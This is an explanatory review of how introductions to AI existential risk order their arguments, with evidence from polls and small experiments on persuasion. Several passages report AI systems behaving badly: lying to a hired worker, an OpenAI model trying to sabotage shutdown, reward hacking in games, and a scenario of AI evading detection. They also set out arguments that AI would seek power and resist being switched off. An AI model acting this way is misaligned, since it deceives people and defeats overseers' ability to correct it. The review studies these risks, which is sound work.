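# Which arguments introductions to AI risk present first, and what is known about their effect

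## What is an AI risk primer, and which arguments can it put first?

An AI risk primer is a text, video, website or short course that makes the case to newcomers for taking existential risk from AI seriously. This risk is the possibility that advanced AI drives humanity extinct or leaves people permanently without control of their own future. The case for concern has several parts, and few of them are obvious to someone who has only used a chatbot. A primer's author has to decide which to present first.

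Primers take many forms. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, is a long article with a ten-minute video for those who prefer to watch. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* takes a non-technical reader about twenty minutes. *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, a forum thread for beginners, describes the website AISafety.info as an interactive FAQ. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a forum post, offers thirteen pages of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* as an introduction. *6. Smarter than us* is a course unit with readings on AI and on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence.

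A primer's format affects how much its writer controls the order in which people see the arguments. A video plays in the same order for everyone, but a visitor to an FAQ may arrive at any question from a search engine and never see the one its editors would have put first.

### The usual case in four steps

Many primers make some version of this argument:

1. AI systems may become far more capable than people.
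2. Their goals may not match ours.
3. They could gain the power to act on those goals.
4. The result could be catastrophic, up to and including human extinction.

AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* says that AI could become more capable than humans. The site's longer *A case for AI safety* gives reasons to expect this: developers could make millions of copies of one system, run them much faster than a human brain, and use them for AI research, which would speed up further AI development.

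A system has a goal, in this sense, if it keeps pushing towards one outcome across different situations, as a chess program does towards checkmate. It need not have feelings or wishes. Developers train a modern system on examples, reward the behaviour they like, and hope that the behaviour carries over to new situations, rather than writing goals into the system line by line. One way this can fail is goal misspecification, where the developers set an objective that differs from what they want and the system pursues it well. AISafety.info gives the example of a system that researchers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game, which went round in a loop collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

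To gain power, an AI system would need a motive and the means. The argument for the motive is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and continued operation. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* argues that a system will probably do better at whatever it is aiming for if nobody can switch it off, and that control over the world helps with just about any aim. As for the means, 80,000 Hours describes hundreds of millions of copies of one system working across the economy, earning money and doing research, until they control enormous resources. Catastrophe could then come through open conflict, or as a by-product if the systems took over land and materials that people need to live.

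*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue from the research group AI Impacts, sets out nearly the same chain under the name "competent non-aligned agents" and lists objections to it. One is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people. Another is that power takes many forms, and greater competence may not outweigh all the others. A third is that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, so its defenders need to explain why corporations have not wiped out humanity.

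The argument can be divided into more than four premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six, including two that shorter versions tend not to state separately: that there will be strong incentives to build powerful systems that act on plans, and that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that maps Carlsmith's premises onto another list, with a separate entry for situational awareness, meaning a system's understanding of what it is and whether it is in training or in use.

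Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5% for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A reader's overall probability is the product of the probabilities she gives each step, assuming the earlier steps hold. Suppose she gives 90% to superhuman ability, 20% to mismatched goals, 80% to the systems gaining power and 90% to catastrophe if they do, for a total of about 13%. Evidence that makes her certain about ability raises the total only to 14%, while an argument that doubles her figure for mismatched goals raises it to 26%. The opening that could change her estimate most is therefore one about the step she doubts most, which may be different for another reader.

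The chain covers systems that act against their makers' intentions but leaves out people who use AI to do harm on purpose. AI Impacts includes such misuse among its ten arguments, while AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* excludes it from the site's scope.

### Five arguments to open with

The opening argument is the first reason for concern that a primer gives. The comparison here is between five of them.

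| Opening argument | What it supports | What the writer must still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | The conclusion as a whole, on trust | Why any of the four steps is true |
| Capability trends | AI may become far more capable than people | Why greater ability would be dangerous |
| Goal misspecification | Its goals may not match ours | That such systems will be very capable and could get their way |
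| Comparisons with humans and other species | Superior ability brings power over others, often to their cost | That AI will outstrip people, and that its goals will clash with ours |
| Recognised harms and incidents | AI already does damage, sometimes against its makers' wishes | How today's damage could grow into a catastrophe |

Unlike the other arguments, expert warnings are testimony. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Readers who trust the signatories can accept the conclusion without following any reasoning, but other readers learn nothing about AI from it. AI Impacts records a reasonable objection to trusting such warnings, which is that most of the relevant expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.

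A capability trend is measured growth in what AI systems can do, such as the length of the software tasks they can complete. It is evidence for the ability step, but not for the later steps. The same trend is also a reason for excitement. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes expected progress, then enormous benefits, then the dangers, and a reader could reasonably follow the argument only as far as the benefits.

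A primer that starts with goal misspecification, by contrast, can easily show what a wrong goal is, using the example of the boat that never finished its race. But the boat hurt nobody, so the writer still has to explain how a system with a wrong goal could hurt people.

The comparison with other species is an argument about power. According to this argument, people dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and a more capable newcomer would dominate people in the same way. The comparison is vivid and needs no technical knowledge, but it assumes that AI will be more capable than people, which is what a capability trend is supposed to establish.

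Recognised harms vary the most in how relevant they are to the four steps. Job losses and invasions of privacy are real grounds for concern about AI, but they support none of the steps. An incident where an AI system breaks out of a test environment is much more relevant, since it involves an unintended aim and a little unintended power. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for leading with nearby harms instead of extinction, but its purpose is to mobilise the public rather than explain the four steps.

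### Opening argument, hook, tone and order

A hook is a story or striking fact that catches attention before the writer has given any reason for concern. It can contain the opening argument, but it need not. Here is a very short primer, invented for the purpose:

> One night last winter, a library's new booking program wrote to nine hundred readers and signed every letter "Margaret". AI systems can do longer and harder jobs each year, and may one day do most of them better than people. Developers cannot yet reliably give these systems the goals they intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals could permanently take control from people, and they might not survive. Hundreds of scientists and executives have signed a statement that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

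The library story is the hook because it is odd enough to keep someone reading. It gives no reason to fear anything, so the opening argument is the capability trend in the second sentence.

Moving the sentence about the signed statement to directly after the library makes expert warnings the primer's opening argument, while the hook and the wording stay the same.
Placing it one position lower, between the trend and the sentence about goals, keeps both the original hook and the original opening argument. Only the overall order changes, so the reader learns that experts are worried before learning what they are worried about.

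A writer can change a primer's tone without changing its argument, hook or order. For example, many people will react quite differently if "they might not survive" becomes "everyone you love will die". A blogger complains in *The basic case for doom* that parables and complex metaphors obscure an argument of a few plain steps. This complaint is about style and doesn't address which step should come first.

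These distinctions matter because asking what a primer should open with combines the questions of which argument works best alone and whether the order of arguments matters. A researcher could test the first by showing one group only the sentence about the trend and another group only the sentence about the experts. She could test the second by showing both groups all five sentences, in a different order for each group. A difference in response caused only by the order is called an order effect. An argument that is weak alone could still belong near the start if it makes readers more patient with what follows. Comparing two published primers can't answer either question because they differ in hook, tone, length and much else.

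### What counts as success

Researchers who test a message can measure several outcomes:

- liking: how clear, compelling or persuasive people rate it
- understanding: whether they can explain the argument afterwards, or at least report that they followed it
- agreement: whether they endorse a claim, for instance that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority
- estimated probability: the figure they put on extinction or loss of control
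- policy support: whether they favour a measure such as compulsory safety tests
- willingness to act: whether they would share the message, give money, or do something that costs effort

How much people like an argument is easy to measure but also easy to over-interpret. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), reports a correlation of .41 between how effective people judge a message to be and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. This means the judgments account for about 17% of the variation in attitudes. Critics add that a correlation across people may not hold across messages. People who rate an advertisement highly may also be those who come to agree with it, but the better-rated of two advertisements may not change more minds. However, *Warning people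 that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites work by Ma and colleagues in which the vaping-prevention advertisements that people found more persuasive did lead to lower susceptibility to vaping later. Ratings therefore probably carry some information, but they are a poor substitute for measuring belief. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness but cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%.

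People can also raise their estimate of the risk without changing which policies they support. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% may already want safety tests, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, so raising her estimate to 10% would not change her vote. She may also want the tests for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In the focus groups behind Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

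Research on climate messages has found a gap between belief and action. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports a test of three messages about what other people do or expect. None of them raised belief in climate change, but one raised support for policy. A message about working together made participants more willing to share climate information online but reduced their tree planting in a task that measured real behaviour. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) draws on data from 51,224 people in 60 countries. Liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them in a tree-planting task. An AI risk primer could likewise raise worry without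 changing behaviour.

### Survey experiments and random assignment

In a survey experiment, researchers write two or more versions of a text, a computer randomly assigns each respondent one version, and everyone then answers the same survey questions. Mutz (2011), in *Population-Based Survey Experiments*, uses the word "experiment" only for studies in which the researcher controls the random assignment.

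Suppose 1,000 people read the library primer, and a randomly chosen half get a version that puts the experts first. Some readers are anxious by temperament, some follow technology news, and some dislike being lectured by scientists, but random assignment spreads them roughly evenly across the two groups. If one group ends up more worried by a margin too large for chance to explain, the only remaining explanation is the order of the sentences. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can therefore treat a difference between groups as the effect of what the groups saw, plus some random noise.

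The same interpretation is much less certain without random assignment. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares. The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the researchers could match before and after answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of those 89 may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Most importantly, no second audience heard a different talk, so we can't tell from the figures whether another opening would have done better or worse.

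Survey experiments also have weaknesses. Respondents may skim. They may also have seen the message before, which EGAP calls a pretreatment effect. If most people have already heard that famous scientists fear AI, a text that repeats it will move them little, even if they were strongly affected when they first heard it. Results may also not carry over to ordinary life. EGAP cites Boas and colleagues, who found that information about corruption had very different effects on support for incumbents in a survey and in a field experiment in the same setting. There is reason to expect such a gap for primers, because people who have agreed to take a survey tend to read past a dull first paragraph, while website visitors can close the tab. A survey may therefore miss much of an opening's effect on whether people keep reading.

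## What do well-known primers open with?

AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* lists about 90 written introductions, from pieces that take under ten minutes to read to a paper that takes about six hours. Many primers have several places to start reading, such as a summary box, an introduction and a first numbered section, so comparing their openings requires a rule for which of these counts as the opening.

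The rule here is to skip the title, any motto and any summary, start at the first sentence of the main text, and record four things:

- the hook, if there is one
- the first reason for concern
- the next reason of a different kind
- the audience, if the author names one

A claim that AI is improving fast counts as a reason because it is a step in the usual argument that AI is dangerous. A story counts as both a hook and a reason if the writer draws a lesson about AI risk from it.

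### Twelve openings

The oldest primer in the comparison is *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part post on the blog Wait But Why. Muehlhauser (2015) thought it was probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since a 2006 book by Ray Kurzweil, as he wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*. Guan (2015) recommended it to lay readers in *Wait But Why*, published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies.

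Kelsey Piper wrote *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) for the news site Vox. Her article is the first reading in the AI unit of the EA Handbook (2020), a set of readings on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). The unit also has its own short introduction, *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*.

Five of the twelve come from 80,000 Hours: a short announcement titled *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), a 2017 article by Robert Wiblin, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), and the two articles from 2025 and 2026 mentioned earlier. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* is a short version of Hilton's article by someone outside 80,000 Hours. The other three come from AISafety.info: *A case for AI safety* and two different texts called *Intro to AI safety*, one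 a four-point overview and the other a short article.

| Primer | Hook | First reason | Second reason | Stated audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 2015 | A time machine to 1750 | Progress is speeding up | AI could improve itself far beyond human level | Not stated |
| 80,000 Hours, 2016 | None | Experts expect AI to surpass people this century | Accidents or misuse | People choosing a career |
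| Wiblin, 2017 | The Industrial Revolution | Experts expect a third revolution, brought by AI | Rapid progress in machine learning | People choosing a career |
| Piper, 2018 | Quotations from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk | Those warnings, and similar ones from researchers | Advances in machine learning | Not stated |
| EA Handbook unit | None | AI may transform the world this century | It may make many decisions for us | Not stated |
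| Hilton, 2022 | – | Many AI experts see a real chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | AI is advancing extremely quickly | Visitors to the website who are new to effective altruism |
| *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* | None | AI is advancing at an impressive rate | Some experts fear a catastrophe | Not stated |
| AISafety.info, overview | None | AI far smarter than people may come soon | Its goals may clash with ours | Not stated |
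| AISafety.info, short article | "Wait, really?" | AI keeps exceeding expectations | Unsafe design or reckless use | Not stated |
| AISafety.info, *A case for AI safety* | Computers beating champions at chess and Go | Human-level AI is approaching rapidly | Nobody knows how the systems work | Not stated |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | An AI lies to a hired worker | The lie, as a sign of where pursuing goals can lead | AI may develop dangerous long-term goals | Anyone who wants to understand the worry, especially people who might work on it |
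| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago | AI may match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks | Society could change faster than people can prepare for | People who want to have a positive impact |

Hilton's row follows the order of his numbered sections, which don't show whether he used a hook. The second reason listed for *A case for AI safety* comes from the summary above its main text.

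Seven of the twelve primers open with capability, four with expert opinion and one with an incident. None opens with goal misspecification or a comparison between species. Wiblin makes that comparison a few paragraphs in, writing that the fate of humanity may come to depend on machines as the fate of gorillas depends on people. The 2026 article from 80,000 Hours mentions the idea of AI as a "second species", but only as one of several arguments it could have made.

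Of the four primers that start with experts, only two open with warnings in the strict sense. Piper quotes Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Hilton's first section is about experts who see a chance of extinction or something as bad. The 2016 announcement and Wiblin's article instead cite experts' forecasts that machines will surpass human abilities this century.

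Wiblin, Piper and Hilton all discuss experts' concerns and then progress in machine learning. Piper writes that people have had this worry since the dawn of computing but that recent advances have brought it into focus. This suggests why the two topics go together, since a newcomer who learns that scientists are worried may well ask why they are worried now, and recent progress explains the timing.

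Three of the hooks come from the history of technology. Urban asks readers to imagine arriving in 1750, before electric light. Wiblin starts with the Industrial Revolution, and the 2026 article starts with people who sleep under the stars and can't picture a city. All three make the point that technology can change life beyond recognition. Wiblin then discusses what experts believe, while the other two discuss what AI may be able to do, so similar hooks can lead to different arguments.

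### How 80,000 Hours changed its order

80,000 Hours has rewritten its case several times, which makes it the best example of how one organisation's opening can change. In July 2025 it replaced Hilton's article with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi. The main sections of the two articles run as follows:

| Section | Hilton, 2022 | Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025 |
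|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many AI experts see a real chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | People will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals |
| 2 | AI is advancing extremely quickly | Such systems may seek power and aim to disempower humanity |
| 3 | Power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's existence | They could succeed |
| 4 | Other risks remain even without power-seeking | People might build them without enough safeguards |
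| 5 | People can tackle these risks | The work is neglected, and progress is possible |
| 6 | The work is extremely neglected | – |

When Hilton announced the article, he said he wanted it to be useful to people new to the issue. He therefore concentrated on power-seeking, which he saw as the biggest problem, and wrote a separate piece on what a catastrophe might look like. He described the expert surveys and the overview of recent advances as background information, so what counts as his opening argument under the coding rule was something he regarded as preparation for the main argument. The arguments listed in the table aren't necessarily the ones authors find strongest.

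Hilton's article also had more than one opening. Its summary box starts with the expectation of substantial progress in AI over the next few decades and covers expert opinion later. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* also puts progress before expert opinion. Its example is Minerva, an AI system that passed 50% on a set of hard school mathematics problems in under a year, when forecasters had expected this to take over four. Whether readers saw expert opinion or progress first therefore depended on which text they read and where they started.

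The order of a primer's arguments may be a poor indicator of how worried its author is. In his August 2022 summary, Hilton gave 80,000 Hours' overall guess of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, which was about 10%. In the version he updated in March 2023, he gave his own guess of about 1% and a median of 15% among the organisation's staff. The first sentence of the summary is the same in both versions, except that "I expect" replaced "We expect".

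Fenwick and Qureshi's article opens with the story of an AI system that hired a worker to solve a visual puzzle and lied when he asked if it was a robot. They concede that the lie "wasn't a huge deal on its own" but present it as an example of how pursuing a goal can lead to deception. The summary box that follows starts with the claim that preventing AI systems from disempowering humanity is one of the most pressing problems of our time. The section that makes the argument comes after the box and begins with the 2023 statement by AI scientists and other notable figures.

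The new version reduces the opening section on experts to one sentence. It also drops the separate section on rapid progress and moves that evidence into the argument about goals. Fenwick and Qureshi point out that AI systems can complete longer and longer software tasks, that longer tasks need longer plans, and that a system which makes and carries out long plans has long-term goals in the sense that matters. Hilton presented progress before the argument about power-seeking, as a reason to take advanced AI seriously, whereas the new version uses it to help show that AI systems will have the kind of goals that could be dangerous.

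In a post announcing the new article, 80,000 Hours gives two main reasons for replacing Hilton's. His article treated power-seeking as the main concern but didn't focus on it entirely, and its case was mostly theoretical. The new article brings together recent evidence that AI systems might develop goals people wouldn't like, undermine people to achieve them, and avoid detection. 80,000 Hours describes this evidence as "far from definitive".

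The available evidence has changed since Wiblin's 2017 article. To explain how a goal could go wrong, Wiblin imagined a drug company whose algorithms must reduce the incidence of cancer. The algorithms design a drug that prevents cancer for years and then kills everyone who has taken it, before they are old enough to develop the disease. Fenwick and Qureshi could cite tests of real systems, including one in which an OpenAI model tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down. They still rely on imagined scenarios for the later steps of their argument, because no AI system has disempowered humanity.

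The new evidence explains why the article includes incidents, but not why it opens with one. 80,000 Hours asks readers for feedback through an anonymous survey, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it tested the two orders against each other. It may have opened with a story because stories feel less abstract, though it doesn't give this as its reason. A commenter on Hilton's 2022 announcement, who had worked with 16- to 18-year-olds in Britain, wrote that many people didn't expect to feel motivated to work on the problem, for example because it seemed more abstract and less visceral than other causes.

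In February 2026 the organisation published *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which introduces the whole range of risks from advanced AI and not just power-seeking. An audio version, Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, sets out the argument in five claims:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields.
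2. This could set off the next radical transformation of society.
3. The transformation could be extremely rapid, especially if AI speeds up AI research.
4. It would raise major challenges, including existential risks.
5. Work on these challenges is neglected, and progress is possible.

Qureshi says that she could have used many other arguments, and that readers needn't accept this one to believe that AI is dangerous. She chose it partly because she expects the other risks to arise amid widespread automation. For example, AI systems that already fill crucial roles in the economy could more easily gather the resources to disempower people. She also says that this argument makes the risks feel especially compelling "to us", meaning 80,000 Hours. People who have worked on a problem for ten years could easily find different arguments compelling from people who have just heard of it, though this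 may still be a sensible way to choose.

The 2026 summary starts with almost the same sentence as Hilton's from 2022. The main difference is that 80,000 Hours now expects substantial AI progress in "the coming decade" rather than "the next few decades".

### AISafety.info puts capability first and experts late

The overview on AISafety.info has four parts, in this order:

1. AI systems far smarter than people may come soon, because progress is fast and need not stop at human level.
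2. These systems may end up opposed to us, because they may pursue goals that don't match ours.
3. The consequences could include human extinction, though AI could also bring great benefits if people develop it safely.
4. Humanity needs to get its act together, since experts are worried and there is no real plan.

This is close to the logical order of the usual case, in which each part answers the question a reader would have after the previous one. For example, a reader who accepts that AI may become far smarter than people will want to know why that would be bad.

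The site's other two introductions also begin with capability, although their hooks differ. This fits the scope of AISafety.info, which covers dangers on the scale of human extinction. According to the site, these dangers are likely to come from future systems that can outsmart people, not from today's systems. A reader has to believe that such systems are possible before anything else on the site will seem relevant. An opening about current harms would introduce a subject that the site mostly does not cover.

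AISafety.info covers expert opinion on the twelfth page of a sequence, *Experts are highly concerned*. The page explains that the site's case is non-technical, so readers may wonder whether people who understand the technicalities agree with it, and might dismiss the whole topic as science fiction if they didn't. It then cites the 2023 statement, signed by the founders of the main companies building the most advanced AI. AISafety.info uses expert opinion to reassure people who have already followed the argument, whereas Piper uses it to persuade people that the subject deserves their attention.

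### Other reasons, and some accidents

*Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* is for readers who start out sceptical. Its author thinks many people doubt the risk because it is hard to visualise. The explainer therefore opens with a brief summary of the problem, followed by the routes by which advanced AI might develop and then four scenarios in which AI wipes out humankind. The author considers the scenarios likely enough to take very seriously, but doesn't claim that any of them is likely.

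Some authors state their conclusion in the title, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that the title doesn't express complete certainty. It compares the title to warning a friend who is about to drink poison that he will die, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. The coding rule ignores titles, but far more people will see a book's title than will read its first page.

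The order that readers see may also be accidental. In December 2022, a reader of the EA Handbook pointed out that the introduction to the unit *6. Smarter than us* seemed to be at its end.

### How much twelve primers can show

The four primers that begin with experts date from 2016 to 2022, and neither of the two from 2025 and 2026 does so. Three of the four come from 80,000 Hours, so the apparent trend is mostly one organisation changing its approach. It is weak evidence that writers in general stopped leading with experts once AI systems gave them more to describe, and Urban had already started with accelerating progress in 2015. The timing is still interesting, because 80,000 Hours moved experts further down even though the 2023 statement had given writers a better expert opening than they had ever had.

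The table shows even less about audience, because seven of the twelve primers don't name one. The clearest pattern is in the 80,000 Hours articles, which all argue that too few people work on the problem or too little money is spent on it. A reader needs to know this to choose a career, but not to judge whether AI is dangerous. Wiblin suggests that people who prefer video start with a TED talk, and that those who already know some computer science start with a more technical talk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

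Twelve primers are also a small sample. If they were a random sample from a very large collection, finding seven that begin with capability would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 32% and 81%. But the sample was not random, and half of the primers are 80,000 Hours articles or a summary of one, while another quarter come from AISafety.info. All twelve are written texts from the web, and books and videos may well open differently. AISafety.info warns that some of the introductions on its own list are more than five years old and could use an update, so even a complete count would mix current and older practice.

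Some entries also depend on judgement. Someone who sees the lie to the hired worker as only a hook would record dangerous goals as the first reason in the 2025 article, and one of the twelve would then open with something close to goal misspecification. A more careful study would have two people code a larger sample separately and report how often they disagreed. It would still describe only what writers do, and an opening could be popular because writers copy each other.

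## Which arguments have moved or repelled the public in tests?

In 2024 AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

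Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' catalogue. The eleventh, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, was a control. It should have no effect, so the pollsters could use it to measure how much answers change for other reasons. They still introduced it like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity.

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. Out of 500 people, that is about 100 moving up and 75 moving down, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time if no argument had any effect. Excluding the people who read about music, the average rise was about 1.3% (presumably percentage points).

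### Which arguments came top and bottom

The table groups the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates. The order within a group has no meaning.

| Result | Argument | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about futures that others find catastrophic |
| Top | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
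| Top | Speed | Events may move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable systems with the wrong goals will gain power |
| Middle | Inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better, and so lose control |
| Near the bottom | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they may have undesired effects on a huge scale |
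| Near the bottom | Large impacts | Large impacts generally bring large risks |
| Near the bottom | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone involved |
| Near the bottom | Music (control) | AI may contribute a lot to music |
| Last | Expert opinion | Relevant experts see a substantial chance of extinction or disempowerment |

The top three arguments are about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, while the middle three require the reader to imagine AI as a rival or a replacement. If this pattern is real, primers such as those of 80,000 Hours and AISafety.info concentrate on the less effective kind of argument.

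But the poll was far too small to rank the arguments. Each argument had about 45 readers, of whom around nine would have moved up and seven down if all the arguments worked equally well. An argument's net score is the percentage of readers who moved up minus the percentage who moved down. With 45 readers, an argument with a true net score of +5 could easily score anywhere from −12 to +22. Even if all eleven arguments had the same effect, the best and worst scores would typically be nearly 30 points apart, a difference of about a dozen people.

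The top three arguments share a theme, and the arguments the pollsters considered weakest did roughly worst. Both are some evidence that the ranking isn't pure noise, although it is easy to find a theme in three arguments after seeing that they came top. AI Impacts describes the project as "a small and scrappy poll", without careful analysis or error checking, and invites others to run better ones.

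The poll also covered only some of the openings that primers use. Its eleven arguments included one from expert opinion, a comparison with other species, and one about competent non-aligned agents, which includes the idea that AI systems may have the wrong goals. None was based on a measured capability trend or a real incident.

### What the music argument revealed

The control, an argument about songs, was the third-worst text at raising estimates but had the third-highest rating for being compelling. On that 1-to-5 scale, all eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3, so the ratings barely separated the control from an argument about human extinction.

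One explanation is that participants rated whether they believed what they read. The claim that AI will contribute to music is easy to believe, and someone could find it compelling without thinking that it shows any danger.

The way people entered their estimates also affected the results. Some typed a number, some used a slider, and others pressed a button to choose a range. People with a slider changed their answers much more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. People with buttons started with substantially lower estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Since the answer format can affect estimates this way, an average rise of 1.3 points is weak evidence that the arguments had an effect.

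### Counterarguments reversed the result

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

The sample was only 40 people, but if those who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 21 to seven would happen only about once in 80 tries. The evidence that the counterarguments caused the split is weaker, because AI Impacts compared different rounds of polling instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments.

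The fall wasn't obviously a mistake, since the AI Impacts catalogue includes some good objections. One objection to the comparison with other species is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Another, to the argument about dangerous tools, is that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make anyone likely to use it. A reader who had never considered these points could reasonably become less worried.

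Still, the format favoured the objections, since they came last and nobody answered them. A commenter on the results suggested following each objection with a response. This might reverse the effect again, or it might cancel out the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists and leave only the effect of the argument. Until someone tests this, the result supports caution about unanswered objections but doesn't justify leaving objections out.

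### Why expert opinion may have come last

The expert argument's last place surprised the pollsters, because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about extinction. The same commenter suggested that anchoring, the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has just seen, might explain the result. The argument's text gave 5% as an example of the "substantial" probability that experts assign to extinction, while the median participant across the poll had started with an estimate of 11%.

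So most people began with a higher figure than the one they then read. A participant who says 11%, learns that experts say 5%, and trusts the experts should lower her estimate. On this account, the text persuaded people to lower their estimates, which is the opposite of what a writer who wants to raise concern would hope for. The commenter also suspected that people initially overstate their beliefs, because the world would look quite different if the typical person truly expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

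If this explanation is right, people who started below 5% should have moved up after reading the same text. Researchers could check this in the answers AI Impacts has made available, although few of the 45 or so people who read this argument would fall into that group. A better test would randomly assign readers to learn that experts say 5%, that a particular expert says 20%, or that experts are worried, with no number given. The argument may also have come last by chance, since one of the eleven had to.

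### A pilot study of four openings

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared four texts similar to openings a primer might use. He gave each to 25 Americans. Five were friends or relatives, and he recruited the other 20 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The Wilson texts were quite different from one another:

- **Expert views:** Toby Ord's ranking of AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, an open letter calling for a pause, and a survey of 2,700 AI researchers.
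- **Literal goals:** an explanation of how AI systems can follow the letter of a goal, including a system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and of why they might seek resources.
- **The child heir:** an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell honest candidates from schemers.
- **Gradual loss of control:** a story in which companies train away visible misbehaviour, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught, and people eventually depend on them too much to switch them off.

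Participants reported whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less" to 3 for "much more".

| Text | Average time | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert views | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| The child heir | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
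| Gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The story came first on both measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If all four texts were equally effective, differences in concern at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. The story also took the longest to read and covered the widest range of events, from small safety incidents to AI systems running companies and military strategy. Its lead could therefore come from its length or content rather than from being a story.

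Overall, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned. Wilson takes this as confirmation that short texts can influence people, but the figure probably overstates how much. He didn't measure concern before the reading, so participants had to judge their own change, and the answer options included three degrees of "more" but only one of "less". He also used no control text. Given the result for the music argument, it would be useful to know how many people would report more concern after reading something irrelevant for three minutes.

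The expert text did much better here than in the AI Impacts poll. It had the second-highest score for concern, and none of its 25 readers became less concerned, even though it also mentioned a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophe. This fits the anchoring account, because readers here weren't asked to estimate the risk, so the low number had no estimate to pull down. The difference could also arise if both studies were too small to rank the texts.

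### Larger experiments on headlines and stories

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is by far the largest test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, and wrote down their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

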